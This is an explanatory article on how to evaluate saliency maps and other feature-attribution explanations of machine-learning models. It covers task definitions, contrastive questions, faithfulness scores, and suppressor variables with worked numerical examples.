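# Defining the expected explanation: how saliency maps and other AI explanations can be graded

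## Saliency maps and the trouble with judging them by eye

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input, usually an image, that scores how important each part is to a machine-learning model's output. It is one of the standard products of explainable AI, the field that studies why models produce the outputs they do. Engineers use saliency maps to look for faults in models, and a doctor or an auditor may see one next to a prediction as the reason for it. Checking whether such a map is right is much harder than checking the prediction.

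An image classifier takes a picture and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class it has learned. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studied a network trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For a photograph of a small dog, such a network might return 0.9 for "pomeranian" and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other 999 classes. The list gives no reasons for these scores, and a saliency map should supply part of what is missing by showing which pixels produced the 0.9. The map describes the network, so a bright patch over the dog's face means that this network's score depends on those pixels. It does not mean that the dog is there, or that a person ought to recognise the breed by its face.

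### Computing a map

The most direct method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for the class of interest. If covering one patch, perhaps the dog's face, with a grey square lowers the score to 0.3, that patch gets a value of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Covering a patch of lawn might lower the score only to 0.88, so the lawn gets 0.02. Repeating this across the whole image produces a grid of values, which software enlarges and lays over the picture. In the example in *Convolutional neural network based decoders for surface codes* (2023), an image of 28 by 28 pixels and a patch of 4 by 4, moved four pixels at a time, give a grid of 7 by 7. A patch gets a negative value when covering it makes the class more probable. *Grad-CAM* (2016) interprets such regions as possible evidence for some other class.

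Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network was identifying the object or relying on its surroundings. In one photograph, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when a square covered the dog's face, and if a ball remained visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, a feature deep inside the network responded most strongly to the lettering on the bodywork, but the final score was most sensitive to the wheel.

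Even this simple procedure involves choices that change the map. The experiments in *Grad-CAM* used squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and favoured 35 as a compromise between a sharp result and a smooth appearance, which is a judgement about the picture rather than the network. The filling also matters, because the network might recognise a grey square as a shape. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that lowers this risk by using random pixels. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that no filling is neutral for every task. Grey squares, for example, would not be neutral for a classifier that detects grey boxes.

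The other common methods each replace the grey square with something else.

- Gradients: each pixel's score is the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, that is, how fast the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains this as swapping the network, close to the given image, for a linear function whose weights give the importance of each pixel.
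- Grad-CAM works on a layer inside the network, where a stack of coarse activation maps records which patterns occur where. It averages the gradient over each map, uses the average as that map's weight and adds the weighted maps together, a calculation that *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) sets out.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, such as an all-black image, and averages the gradients on the way from there to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline.
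- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model are the scores.
- SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each adds, on average, to groups of the others. The features are the players and the model's output is the payout. An exact calculation is usually too slow, so the common version approximates it with altered copies and a linear fit, as *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) describes.

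Most of these methods work as well on a table of measurements as on a photograph. Methods that give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a blood test) an importance score are called feature attribution methods, and a saliency map shows those scores for an image.

### A task without an answer key

Every photograph in a classification test comes with a label, so anyone can compare systems by counting their errors, without relying on opinion. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, according to Zeiler and Fergus, the winning network had an error rate of 16.4% and the runner-up 26.1%.

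Normally, no label records which pixels in a photograph really drove the network's score, so a saliency map cannot be checked against one. People cannot write the label by looking at the photograph, because they do not know what drove the score either. Mucsányi and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because if the true explanation of a model's output were available, it would itself be a good explanation, and nobody would need a method for producing one.

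Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show the consequence with a single patient. A neural network predicts that she has diabetes, and four methods explain the prediction. The follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, lists her values: age 37, four pregnancies, a glucose reading of 154 and a body-mass index of 31.3. Gradients ranks her diabetes pedigree function first, a number that summarises family history. SHAP ranks glucose first and gives body-mass index a negative score, which would mean that her weight counted against the diagnosis. LIME and Integrated Gradients both give body-mass index a positive score, but LIME gives insulin a negative score, while Integrated Gradients gives one to blood pressure.

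The network, the patient and the output are the same in all four cases, but SHAP and LIME can disagree about body-mass index without either being wrong, because strictly speaking they measure different things. Rawal and colleagues write several of these methods as one fitting problem. The problem starts with a cloud of altered records *n* around the patient's record *x*. The solution is the set of importance scores *I* that brings the straight-line estimate *f(x) + I · (n − x)* as close as possible, in squared error, to the network's actual output *f(n)*. If the cloud is made with random noise that has a bell-shaped distribution, the solution is LIME. As the noise shrinks towards nothing, the solution becomes the gradient. If the cloud instead comes from replacing some of the patient's values with the average values in the data, suitably weighted, the solution is SHAP. A feature could therefore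 push the output one way in comparison with slightly different patients and the other way in comparison with the average patient. The four plots don't show which comparison each one uses.

A doctor would probably prefer LIME or Integrated Gradients, because a body mass index of 31.3 is in the obese range and obesity raises the risk of diabetes. But this is knowledge about diabetes, and the network may have learned something else. Rawal and colleagues also apply their own test, AXE, which measures how well one can recover the network's output for this patient from similar patients, using only the features that an explanation ranks highest. With four features and five similar patients, SHAP scores 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4. SHAP scores highest despite its medically odd sign, but I would not read that as proof that the sign is right, because AXE ranks features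 by the size of their scores and ignores the direction. Also, with only five similar patients, a difference of 0.2 presumably amounts to one patient.

### What the viewer compares the map with

People are more tempted to judge a saliency map by their expectations when the input is a photograph, because anyone can see where the object is. The right map depends on the picture, the class and the model. As Mucsányi and colleagues observe, a person inspecting the map can see the picture and the class but not how the model works. The viewer can therefore only compare the map with their own idea of the object, which the textbook treats as a form of confirmation bias.

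Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize cars from photographs in which nearly every car is on a highway, and its score now depends mostly on the road. One saliency method highlights the road, and another highlights the outline of the car. Most viewers will prefer the second map, even though it misrepresents the classifier, and dismiss the first, which is their only evidence of the classifier's fault. Being suspicious of odd maps in general does not help either, because a highlighted road may mean that the classifier relies on the road or that the method failed on a sound classifier, and viewers cannot tell which by looking at the map.

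Published papers have relied on this kind of evidence. In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues quote the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, which reports that the results for a translation model "make intuitive sense" because the English input word "morning" receives most of the credit for the German output word "morgen". The model might still have used some other word. They also object that if intuition is the standard, no explanation could reveal that a model relies on something people have not yet discovered. People admired Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, for its crisp outlines of the objects in a photograph. Those outlines barely changed when researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, so they depended more on the edges in the photograph than on anything the network had learned.

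Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output; some papers call it correctness, fidelity or soundness. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the reason people would give. In the example above, the map that outlines the car is plausible but unfaithful, while the map that highlights the road is faithful but implausible. When a classifier does use the car, one map can be both, so the two are easy to confuse. User ratings of how good a map looks measure plausibility.

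Pictures of a network's workings can still be a good source of ideas. Zeiler and Fergus inspected images of what the early layers of an existing network responded to and noticed gaps and distortions, so they reduced the width of the filters from 11 pixels to 7 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4. Classification improved, as measured on labelled photographs rather than judged from the cleaner pictures.

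### How common the gap is

In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that explainability research has produced methods faster than definitions. To support this, they assessed 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences of 2023–2024, using the same 20 yes-or-no questions for each. The main contribution was a new method in 77% of the papers, while only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation should achieve. About 56% reported experiments on faithfulness, so most researchers do test their methods in some way, but a test of faithfulness needs a statement of what the explanation should be faithful to.

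Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had in its rising predictive accuracy. This is their answer to the objection that deep learning also grew by trial and error, with theory following later. The contrast between the two kinds of task supports their argument, since researchers used error rates on labelled photographs to decide which networks to keep.

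The counts come from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the papers. The researchers checked its answers on 25 randomly chosen pairs of paper and question and agreed with 22 of them (88%). An error rate of about one in eight hardly affects the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it is as large as the share of papers found to have a definition (11%). That share also varied from 7% to 16% between conferences. The researchers asked only whether a paper claims to contain a *mathematical* definition, so a paper that states its goal precisely in words would count as having none, although they accept such statements themselves. Only 18% of the papers dealt mainly with saliency maps or other feature attribution, so the result describes explainability research in general.

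The same researchers surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project, about 70% of them academics. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part; about three quarters rated the methods as moderately or significantly helpful. Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Respondents could name more than one check, and the most common, also at 44.1%, was comparing the explanation with expert knowledge, which tests whether it seems plausible to a better-informed viewer. Only 35.3% had used a quantitative metric. Five people said they had not checked at all because the explanation matched what they expected.

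## Stating the question that the explanation must answer

Grading a saliency map starts with a written statement of what the map should explain. Researchers have mostly asked for the parts of this statement separately. The table combines them into a task definition with ten fields, ordered so that each entry narrows the choices for those below it. The example uses photographs that a classifier labels "sports car", with "convertible" as its second choice.

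| Field | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and input | The exact trained model and the inputs for the test | One trained network and 100 photographs of sports cars |
| Question | The output that needs explaining | Why did the network choose this label? |
| Contrast | The alternative, if there is one | "Convertible" |
| Level of detail | A single class or a group of classes | A single class |
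| Recipient and purpose | Who will use the answer, and for what | A developer deciding whether to collect more photographs of convertibles |
| Form of answer | A map, a top-k list (the k highest-ranked features) or a sentence | A map, of which only the top 10% of pixels count |
| Expected explanation | The right answer, or a property that a right answer must have | Covering the marked area narrows the network's preference for "sports car" over "convertible" more than covering the same shape elsewhere |
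| Score | The calculation, with all its settings | The fall in the gap between the two probabilities when grey covers the area |
| Pass mark | The result that counts as success | A larger fall than for the shape elsewhere in at least 90 of the 100 photographs |
| Judges | Who or what applies the score | A program; nobody rates the maps |

The question can be about one prediction or the model's behaviour in general. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) calls methods that explain individual predictions "local", and gives loan approvals and medical diagnoses as cases that need them. A saliency map for one photograph is local, so it cannot show that the network recognises every sports car by its wheels.

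The contrast needs its own field because the wording of a why-question often leaves it out. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) use the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" A speaker who stresses "Adam" wants to know why he, rather than someone else, ate it, while a speaker who stresses "apple" wants to know why he chose that rather than some other food. A request for a saliency map has no such stress, so the definition has to name the alternative.

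Harding and colleagues also give a reason for naming the recipient. Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, Bob asks why, and she says she was in Rome. This is a poor explanation if Bob knows that it rained in Rome all week, or if he already knew about the trip. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define the purpose more exactly, as a decision with payoffs. What the recipient knows affects a saliency map's usefulness but not its faithfulness. A developer who already knows that the network relies on wheels learns nothing from a map of the wheels, but the map is still correct.

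The expected explanation can be stated in words, but Moshkovitz and colleagues want it to specify what is being explained and to whom. They also ask whether any experiment could refute it. "The map should show the important parts of the car" fails that test because no result would contradict it.

### One photograph, several right maps

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) arranges the questions people ask about a classification along two axes. The first is the reference frame. A pointwise question is why the network predicted class A, and a contrastive question is why it predicted A rather than B. The second is granularity, or level of detail. A question can concern a single class, such as "sports car", or a group, such as all cars. Questions can also be mixed, such as why the network predicted "sports car" and not any of the other cars.

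A very simple network shows how much the right map depends on this choice. Suppose it has only two classes, "sports car" and "convertible", and computes the raw score of each by adding contributions from three regions of the photograph. The wheels add 3 points to both classes. The low nose adds 2 points to "sports car" and nothing to "convertible". The open roof adds 1 point to "sports car" and 2 to "convertible".

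| Region | Why a sports car? | Why a sports car and not a convertible? | Why a car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Nose | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Roof | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The "sports car" column lists the contributions to that class. Subtracting the contributions to "convertible" gives the contrastive column, and adding them gives the group column. The regions rank differently for each of the three questions, although the network and the photograph are the same. The wheels matter most for the pointwise question, but they support both classes equally, so they don't matter for the contrastive one. All three columns are exact, so any differences between the maps come from the questions.

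The same arithmetic can be applied to real methods. Grad-CAM normally uses the gradient of one class score. Elisha and colleagues describe a contrastive version that uses the gradient of the difference between two class scores. It keeps negative values because evidence against the chosen class is informative here. To explain a group of classes, they apply a method to the sum of the classes' scores. Their "car" group has ten classes, including minivan, jeep, cab and ambulance.

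Requesting a saliency map for a different class may barely change the map. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) made two maps for each photograph, one for the network's most probable class and one for the runner-up, and measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped. They tested whether the median overlap was below half. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, they found evidence that it was on only one of four networks, DenseNet, and that evidence disappeared when they computed the maps from a different layer of the network.

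Williamson and colleagues treat a high overlap as a failure of the method. That is reasonable for a contrastive question, but less so for a pointwise one. In the simple network, the wheels contribute most to both classes, so two correct pointwise maps would both mark the wheels. The runner-up is often a similar class, and the network may use the same region for both. We can't distinguish that case from a faulty method without knowing what the network uses.

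Their own method, also called CASE, is contrastive. It takes the gradient for a class and removes the part shared with the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with that class. Its maps for the two classes differed enough on all four networks. But on the VGG network, covering the 5% of pixels it ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by only 0.132 on average, against 0.154 for the rival method LayerCAM. Williamson and colleagues explain that the features that distinguish a class are not always the ones that contribute most to its probability. A deletion test covers the highest-ranked parts and measures how far the score falls. If it measures only one class's score, it is therefore a poor way to grade an answer to a contrastive question.

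### What to settle before seeing a map

The person setting the task should decide on the question, contrast, level of detail, expected explanation, score and pass mark before seeing any of the maps to be graded. If people will act as judges, the task setter should also finalise their instructions beforehand. Choices that cannot affect the grade, such as the heatmap's colours, can be made later.

If the question is not specified, almost any map can pass. In the simple network, a map that highlights the wheels is a correct answer to "why a sports car?", and one that highlights the nose is a correct answer to "why not a convertible?". A map that highlights the roof looks wrong for both questions, but it correctly shows the evidence for "convertible" over "sports car". A judge who sees the map before settling on a question can always find one that the map answers, and will probably do so without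 noticing.

The score's settings leave similar room for choice. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) shows that seemingly small changes to widely used settings can completely change the result of a faithfulness test. It treats the search for such changes as an optimisation problem, for example to raise the score of one chosen method. Deliberate manipulation is the extreme case, but researchers usually pick these settings by their own judgement or copy them from earlier studies, so someone who tries a few and keeps the most sensible-looking result could skew the score unintentionally.

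Williamson and colleagues give a small example of a threshold set in advance. Their method removes the gradient that a class shares with the classes it is confused with, so the map is almost empty if nearly all of the gradient is shared. Before looking at the results, they decided to count a map as a failure if less than a millionth of the gradient was left, and they also checked limits a hundred times higher and lower. None of the 4,774 maps failed under any of the three limits. This rules out a limit chosen to hide failures, but the limit was very lenient. A map based on a thousandth of the gradient would have passed all three checks. Setting a threshold in advance prevents later adjustment but doesn't make the threshold strict, so the definition should also give a reason for the number.

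### Scoring the answer to a contrastive question

Elisha and colleagues propose four scores, each for a different kind of question. The one for two competing classes is the Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS):

*CCS = area under the curve of f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α)*

Here *f_A* and *f_B* are the probabilities of classes A and B, and *x_α* is the photograph after blacking out the fraction *α* of pixels that the map ranks highest. *α* rises from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. In the experiments, A is the network's top class and B is the highest-scoring other class from the same group.

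The direction of the map is easy to get wrong. The formula uses the map for B over A and removes the evidence it marks for B, the runner-up. If the map is right, this lowers B's score more than A's, so the gap between them stays wide.

Suppose the network gives the whole photograph 0.60 for "sports car" (A) and 0.30 for "convertible" (B). One map marks the open roof, which favours "convertible". Covering the 10% of pixels it ranks highest changes the probabilities to 0.70 and 0.10, a gap of 0.60. The table compares this map with a random map and a map of the nose at three steps. With only three steps, the area divided by its width is a quarter of the first gap, plus half of the second, plus a quarter of the third.

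| Share of pixels removed | Gap, map of the roof | Gap, random map | Gap, map of the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| CCS | 0.335 | 0.140 | −0.045 |

The map of the nose gets the lowest score, even though it is the right answer to "why a sports car and not a convertible?", the question Elisha and colleagues use to introduce CCS. It scores low because it marks the evidence for A, while the formula is designed for maps that mark the evidence for B. Anyone who used the formula with maps in the wrong direction would rank good methods below bad ones. The contrast field should therefore specify the class the map supports as well as the two classes it compares.

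The random map scores 0.140, so the chance level is not zero. The network's output favored "sports car" from the start, and part of that lead remains when random pixels are removed. A random map would probably score higher on a photograph where the network was more confident. A CCS value is therefore hard to interpret without the random score for the same network and photographs, which the published tables do not include.

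The other three scores also cover pixels in steps. For "why a sports car and not other cars?", the score combines the fall in the probability of "sports car" with the average rise in the probabilities of the other car classes. For "why a car?", the score is the average fall across all car classes. For "why a car and not a truck?", it combines the average fall across the car classes with the average rise across the truck classes.

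Elisha and colleagues used these four scores to compare five explanation methods on each of two convolutional networks and two vision transformers (a newer type of image classifier), using three collections of photographs. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which extends the averaging of gradients in Integrated Gradients to layers inside the network, came first on every score in all twelve combinations of network and collection. On the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, SHAP and Integrated Gradients followed in that order, except that Grad-CAM and Score-CAM swapped places once. The order on the transformers never changed.

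47 of 48 rankings agreed with the usual order for their type of network. Changing the question changed the scores a great deal but hardly affected the ranking, so someone who only wanted to choose the best of these methods could have used any of the four scores. The question may still matter, because Elisha and colleagues adapted every method to the question before scoring it. A more direct test, which the tables don't include, would apply CCS to an ordinary "why a sports car?" map and a contrastive map from the same method, and measure how much worse the ordinary map scores.

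They also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because the two group scores are higher. But the scores are not on a common scale. The probabilities add up to one, so the average fall across a group of at least five classes cannot exceed 0.2, while the gap in CCS can reach 1. Yet on the convolutional networks, IIA gets about 46 for "why a car?" and about 25 on CCS. So the published numbers cannot be plain percentages of the formulas, and comparing one score with another is unsafe.

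The results on CDROP, an older contrastive score, are harder to interpret. On the convolutional networks, IIA came third on all three collections, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, because it does not fit how focused IIA's maps look. That reasoning judges the score by whether the expected method wins, and partly by how the maps look. They also have independent objections, for example that CDROP inherits a threshold that works badly for maps with few zero values. But three of the four researchers also helped develop IIA. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) that developers can make their own method look especially faithful through their choice of metric. Nothing in the published results shows that this happened here, and IIA also led on the three other older scores in the comparison. Still,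 results on a score chosen by people with no stake in any of the methods would be stronger evidence.

### Different recipients, different questions

Haufe and colleagues describe three people who may want an explanation of a model. A regulator wants to know whether a protected attribute, such as sex or race, unduly affects hiring decisions. A physician wants to be sure that a clinical model does not rely on features that accompany a disease but have no biological relevance. A developer wants a list of every feature the model uses so that they can remove the rest.

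Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can answer the developer's, the regulator's and the physician's questions. Suppose a hiring model gives some weight to sex. Knowing this is enough for the developer to decide to keep the feature. The regulator still needs to know what the weight does, because the model may be favouring one sex or may be using sex to cancel its influence on another feature, which would make sex a suppressor variable. Similarly, a list of the features a model uses does not show a physician which of them are biologically relevant. According to Haufe and colleagues, most feature attribution methods are aimed at the developer's question, so the maps they produce do not show a regulator whether the model discriminates.

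The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that purpose often plays a small part in the choice of method. Respondents could name several goals: about 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to increase trust, and 53% wanted to debug a model. When asked why they had picked their method, 53% cited easy implementation or good documentation, 47% its popularity, and only 29% rigorous research. These answers do not show that anyone's method was unsuitable.

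Haufe and colleagues propose a process that starts from the recipient:

1. Find out what information the users and other affected people need.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and exact problems.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test them on data for which the right explanation is known.
6. Improve further qualities, such as robustness.

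In their account, a developer usually starts with an algorithm and then looks for datasets on which it seems useful. Since the developer picks which experiments to run and report, an apparent strength may be a coincidence. They mention that the paper introducing LIME never defined which features were correct to highlight. The algorithm itself therefore served as the definition of importance, so LIME could not fail a test against that definition.

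Their process is meant for developing methods, but someone who only grades explanations also needs most of it. The first two steps supply everything in the task definition from the question to the expected explanation, and the fifth supplies the score. The second step is the hardest to check because, as Haufe and colleagues admit, no formal procedure can prove that a formal requirement captures what people wanted. They recommend using interviews, questionnaires and teams from several disciplines, and working on needs and requirements together.

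### Defining first or exploring first

Some researchers would object that fixing definitions early slows down useful work. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want the field to put definitions before new methods, set out versions of this objection themselves. One is that many current methods are broken or misleading, so building careful foundations around them wastes effort that could go into new ideas. Another is that informal methods give practitioners quick insights, while foundations may take years.

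Moshkovitz and colleagues answer the worry about broken methods persuasively, because a definition describes a goal and a test and need not refer to any existing method. The regulator's question about hiring would be the same if LIME and SHAP disappeared. Their answer about speed is weaker. They argue that strong foundations will eventually bring larger advances and fewer dead ends, which is plausible, but they have no example from explainability in which defining first saved time. In their own survey, most respondents found explanation methods helpful without such foundations, although Moshkovitz and colleagues point to earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

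Haufe and colleagues use algorithmic recourse to support defining a problem before developing methods for it. Algorithmic recourse is the task of telling a person, such as a rejected loan applicant, what to change to get a different decision. Karimi and colleagues defined it as finding the smallest intervention that changes the output, within a model of what causes what. This definition let them show that solving the problem in general requires complete knowledge of those causal relationships, which observational data cannot supply. They then developed methods that work with partial knowledge. Testing one algorithm after another might never have revealed why the general problem could not be solved from observational data.

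The two sides are closer than the objection suggests. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they describe their order as a logical dependency rather than a timetable. A researcher may start with an application or an odd result and write the definition later, but cannot count the maps that inspired the definition as evidence that the method meets it. The researcher can instead explore on one set of photographs, write the definition, and then grade on photographs that nobody has yet examined with a saliency method. This requires some extra data but does not restrict exploration.

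## Deciding what makes an explanation right

An expected explanation can come from four different standards, and they can give different answers for the same photograph.

- Model standard: the explanation reports what the model computes. This is faithfulness, used as the answer key.
- Data standard: the explanation marks the parts of the input that carry information about the target, which is the quantity the model has to predict.
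- Expert standard: the explanation marks what a competent person would point to.
- Use standard: the explanation lets a user do a stated job.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. It therefore labels a husky in snow as a wolf. The table shows the right map for that photograph.

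| Standard | Right map for "Why a wolf?" |
|---|---|
| Model | The snow |
| Data | The snow and the animal, if the data are the training photographs; only the animal, if wolves and huskies appear in snow equally often |
| Expert | The animal |
| Use | Any map that lets the user foresee this kind of mistake |

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, explicitly separate the model standard from the data standard. They choose the model standard even for models that rely on spurious correlations, so they would grade a map of the snow as fully correct. A grader using the expert standard would reject the same map, just as most viewers would dismiss the map of the highway in the car example.

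The data standard depends on which photographs count as the data, although it looks more objective than the expert standard. In the 20 training photographs, snow appears in every picture of a wolf and in no others, so the photographs don't show whether the classifier was supposed to learn to detect snow or wolves. As Mucsányi and colleagues point out, people define tasks, so tasks are not inherent to the data.

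The LIME researchers applied the use standard. They showed people ten predictions, including a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. More than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and a little less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, trust fell substantially. The sample was small, as the researchers acknowledge. Lower trust counted as success only because the researchers had built a bad classifier on purpose, so even this test of usefulness required someone to know in advance how the model worked.

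### A feature that helps without informing

Snow is at least associated with the label in the training photographs. The model and data standards can also disagree about a feature that has no association with the target at all. Haufe and colleagues give a very small example. The target is *Y*, and the model receives two measurements. *X2* is independent of *Y*, and *X1* is a distorted version of the target:

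*X1 = Y − X2*

The model adds the two measurements. Since *X1 + X2 = Y − X2 + X2 = Y*, its output is always right. *X2* is a suppressor variable, which means it carries no information about the target, but the model needs it to cancel the distortion in *X1*.

Suppose *Y* is 1 and *X2* is 3. Then *X1* is −2 and the output is −2 + 3 = 1. There are three ways to check whether *X2* matters.

- Blank *X2* in the input, setting it to 0 and leaving *X1* alone. The output falls from 1 to −2, so *X2* matters a great deal.
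- Change *X2* in the world, say from 3 to 5. *X1* then changes too, from −2 to −4, and the output stays at 1.
- Collect many cases and compare *X2* with *Y*. They are independent, so *X2* on its own is useless for predicting the target.

Under the data standard, *X2* does not belong in the explanation. Under the model standard, it belongs only if the task setter means the model's response to an edited input, rather than to a change in the world. Under the use standard, the answer depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to know whether the system can do without the *X2* sensor needs to see *X2* in the explanation. Someone who wants to change *Y* cannot do so by changing *X1* or *X2*, because neither measurement affects *Y*.

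In a more realistic example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and age becomes a suppressor. A doctor might also say that a patient's pressure is high *for her age*, so the expert standard could include age even though the data standard excludes it.

### The statistical association property

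Haufe and colleagues state the data standard as a condition that one can test, the statistical association property. A feature attribution method has this property if every feature to which it gives a (statistically significant) non-zero score is associated with the target:

*score of Xj is not zero ⇒ Xj and Y are not independent*

The underlying definition of importance comes from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then derived what popular methods do with a suppressor. In their problem, the target is −1 or 1, *X1* is the target plus noise, and *X2* is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations *s1* and *s2* and correlation *c*. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights on *X1* and *X2* are in the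 ratio

*1 : −c · s1/s2*

The negative weight subtracts the shared noise. In one example from Wilming and colleagues, *c* = 0.8, *s1²* = 0.8 and *s2²* = 0.5, which makes the ratio about 1 : −1.01. The uninformative feature therefore gets slightly more weight, in absolute value, than the only informative one. Keeping only the highest-ranked features would not remove the suppressor, and they mention cases where its weight is more than twice as large as the informative feature's.

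These methods give the suppressor a non-zero score and so lack the property:

- Gradients, because the gradient of a linear model is its weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, also reduces to the weights in its standard form.
- LIME, which approximately recovers the weights.
- Integrated Gradients, for any baseline that differs from the input.
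- SHAP, in both of its common versions.
- Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. That change always involves *X2*.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, and partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies.

Pixel flipping, a deletion test, also assigns importance to the suppressor. A method that highlights *X2* will therefore do well on a test that removes *X2* and measures how much worse the model gets. The test and the method use the same standard, so their agreement is not evidence about the data.

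Some methods give the suppressor exactly zero. The Pattern method scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. M-plots show the average output among cases that share a feature's value, and FIRM measures how much that average varies. In the example with *X1 = Y − X2*, the output equals *Y* and is independent of *X2*, so all three methods give *X2* zero. A Shapley value based on the share of variance explained also gives zero when it reuses one trained model, but not when it compares models trained separately on each set of features. The successful methods all use the relationships among the features in the data as well as the model.

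The property forbids scores for uninformative features but does not require scores for informative ones, so a completely blank map would satisfy it. It also considers features one at a time. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are in different positions, and all combinations of positions are equally common. Neither switch alone helps predict whether the lamp is on, so the property would forbid highlighting either, although together they determine the lamp's state. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative and leave interactions like this to later work. Photographs pose a further difficulty because an object such as a dog can appear anywhere in the frame, so a single pixel position may be almost unrelated to the label. The property is better suited to tables, aligned medical scans, and photographs with a cue in a fixed place.

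### Describing the model or describing the data

A developer of attribution methods could reply that a score for *X2* is not a mistake, because the model does add *X2* and the method is only meant to describe the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) defends both aims and argues that the choice between them should depend on the application. It compares two versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they handle features that are not yet "known".

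According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the interventional version measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, while the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes once someone has observed the feature.

The suppressor example shows what each version does. Let *Y* be −1 or 1 and *X2* be 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. Then *X1* averages −2 and *X2* averages 2. The case to explain is again *X1* = −2 and *X2* = 3, with output 1.

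| Known features | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *X1* | 0 | 0 |
| *X2* | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions give different results when only *X2* is known. The interventional version keeps *X2* at 3 and fills in *X1* independently of it, so the average output is 3 − 2 = 1. The conditional version uses only real cases in which *X2* is 3. Half of them have *Y* = 1 and half have *Y* = −1, so the expected output is 0.

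Averaging what each feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second gives interventional values of 0 for *X1* and 1 for *X2*, the suppressor. The conditional values are ½ each. Chen and colleagues call the conditional version "true to the data", but it also lacks the statistical association property. It credits *X2* for being informative together with *X1*, while Haufe and colleagues require a feature to be informative alone. A task setter who chooses the data standard still has to say whether a feature must be informative alone or can be informative only in combination with others.

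Both versions have known weaknesses. The interventional version can feed the model impossible inputs. For example, *X1* = −2 with *X2* = 1 is a real case, but *X1* = −4 with *X2* = 1 is not, because it would imply that *Y* is −3. The conditional version can credit a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people, leaving out body-mass index. Body-mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it is correlated with features that the model does use. The nonzero value would be wrong as a description of the model, though it could help reveal that a model is using a protected attribute indirectly.

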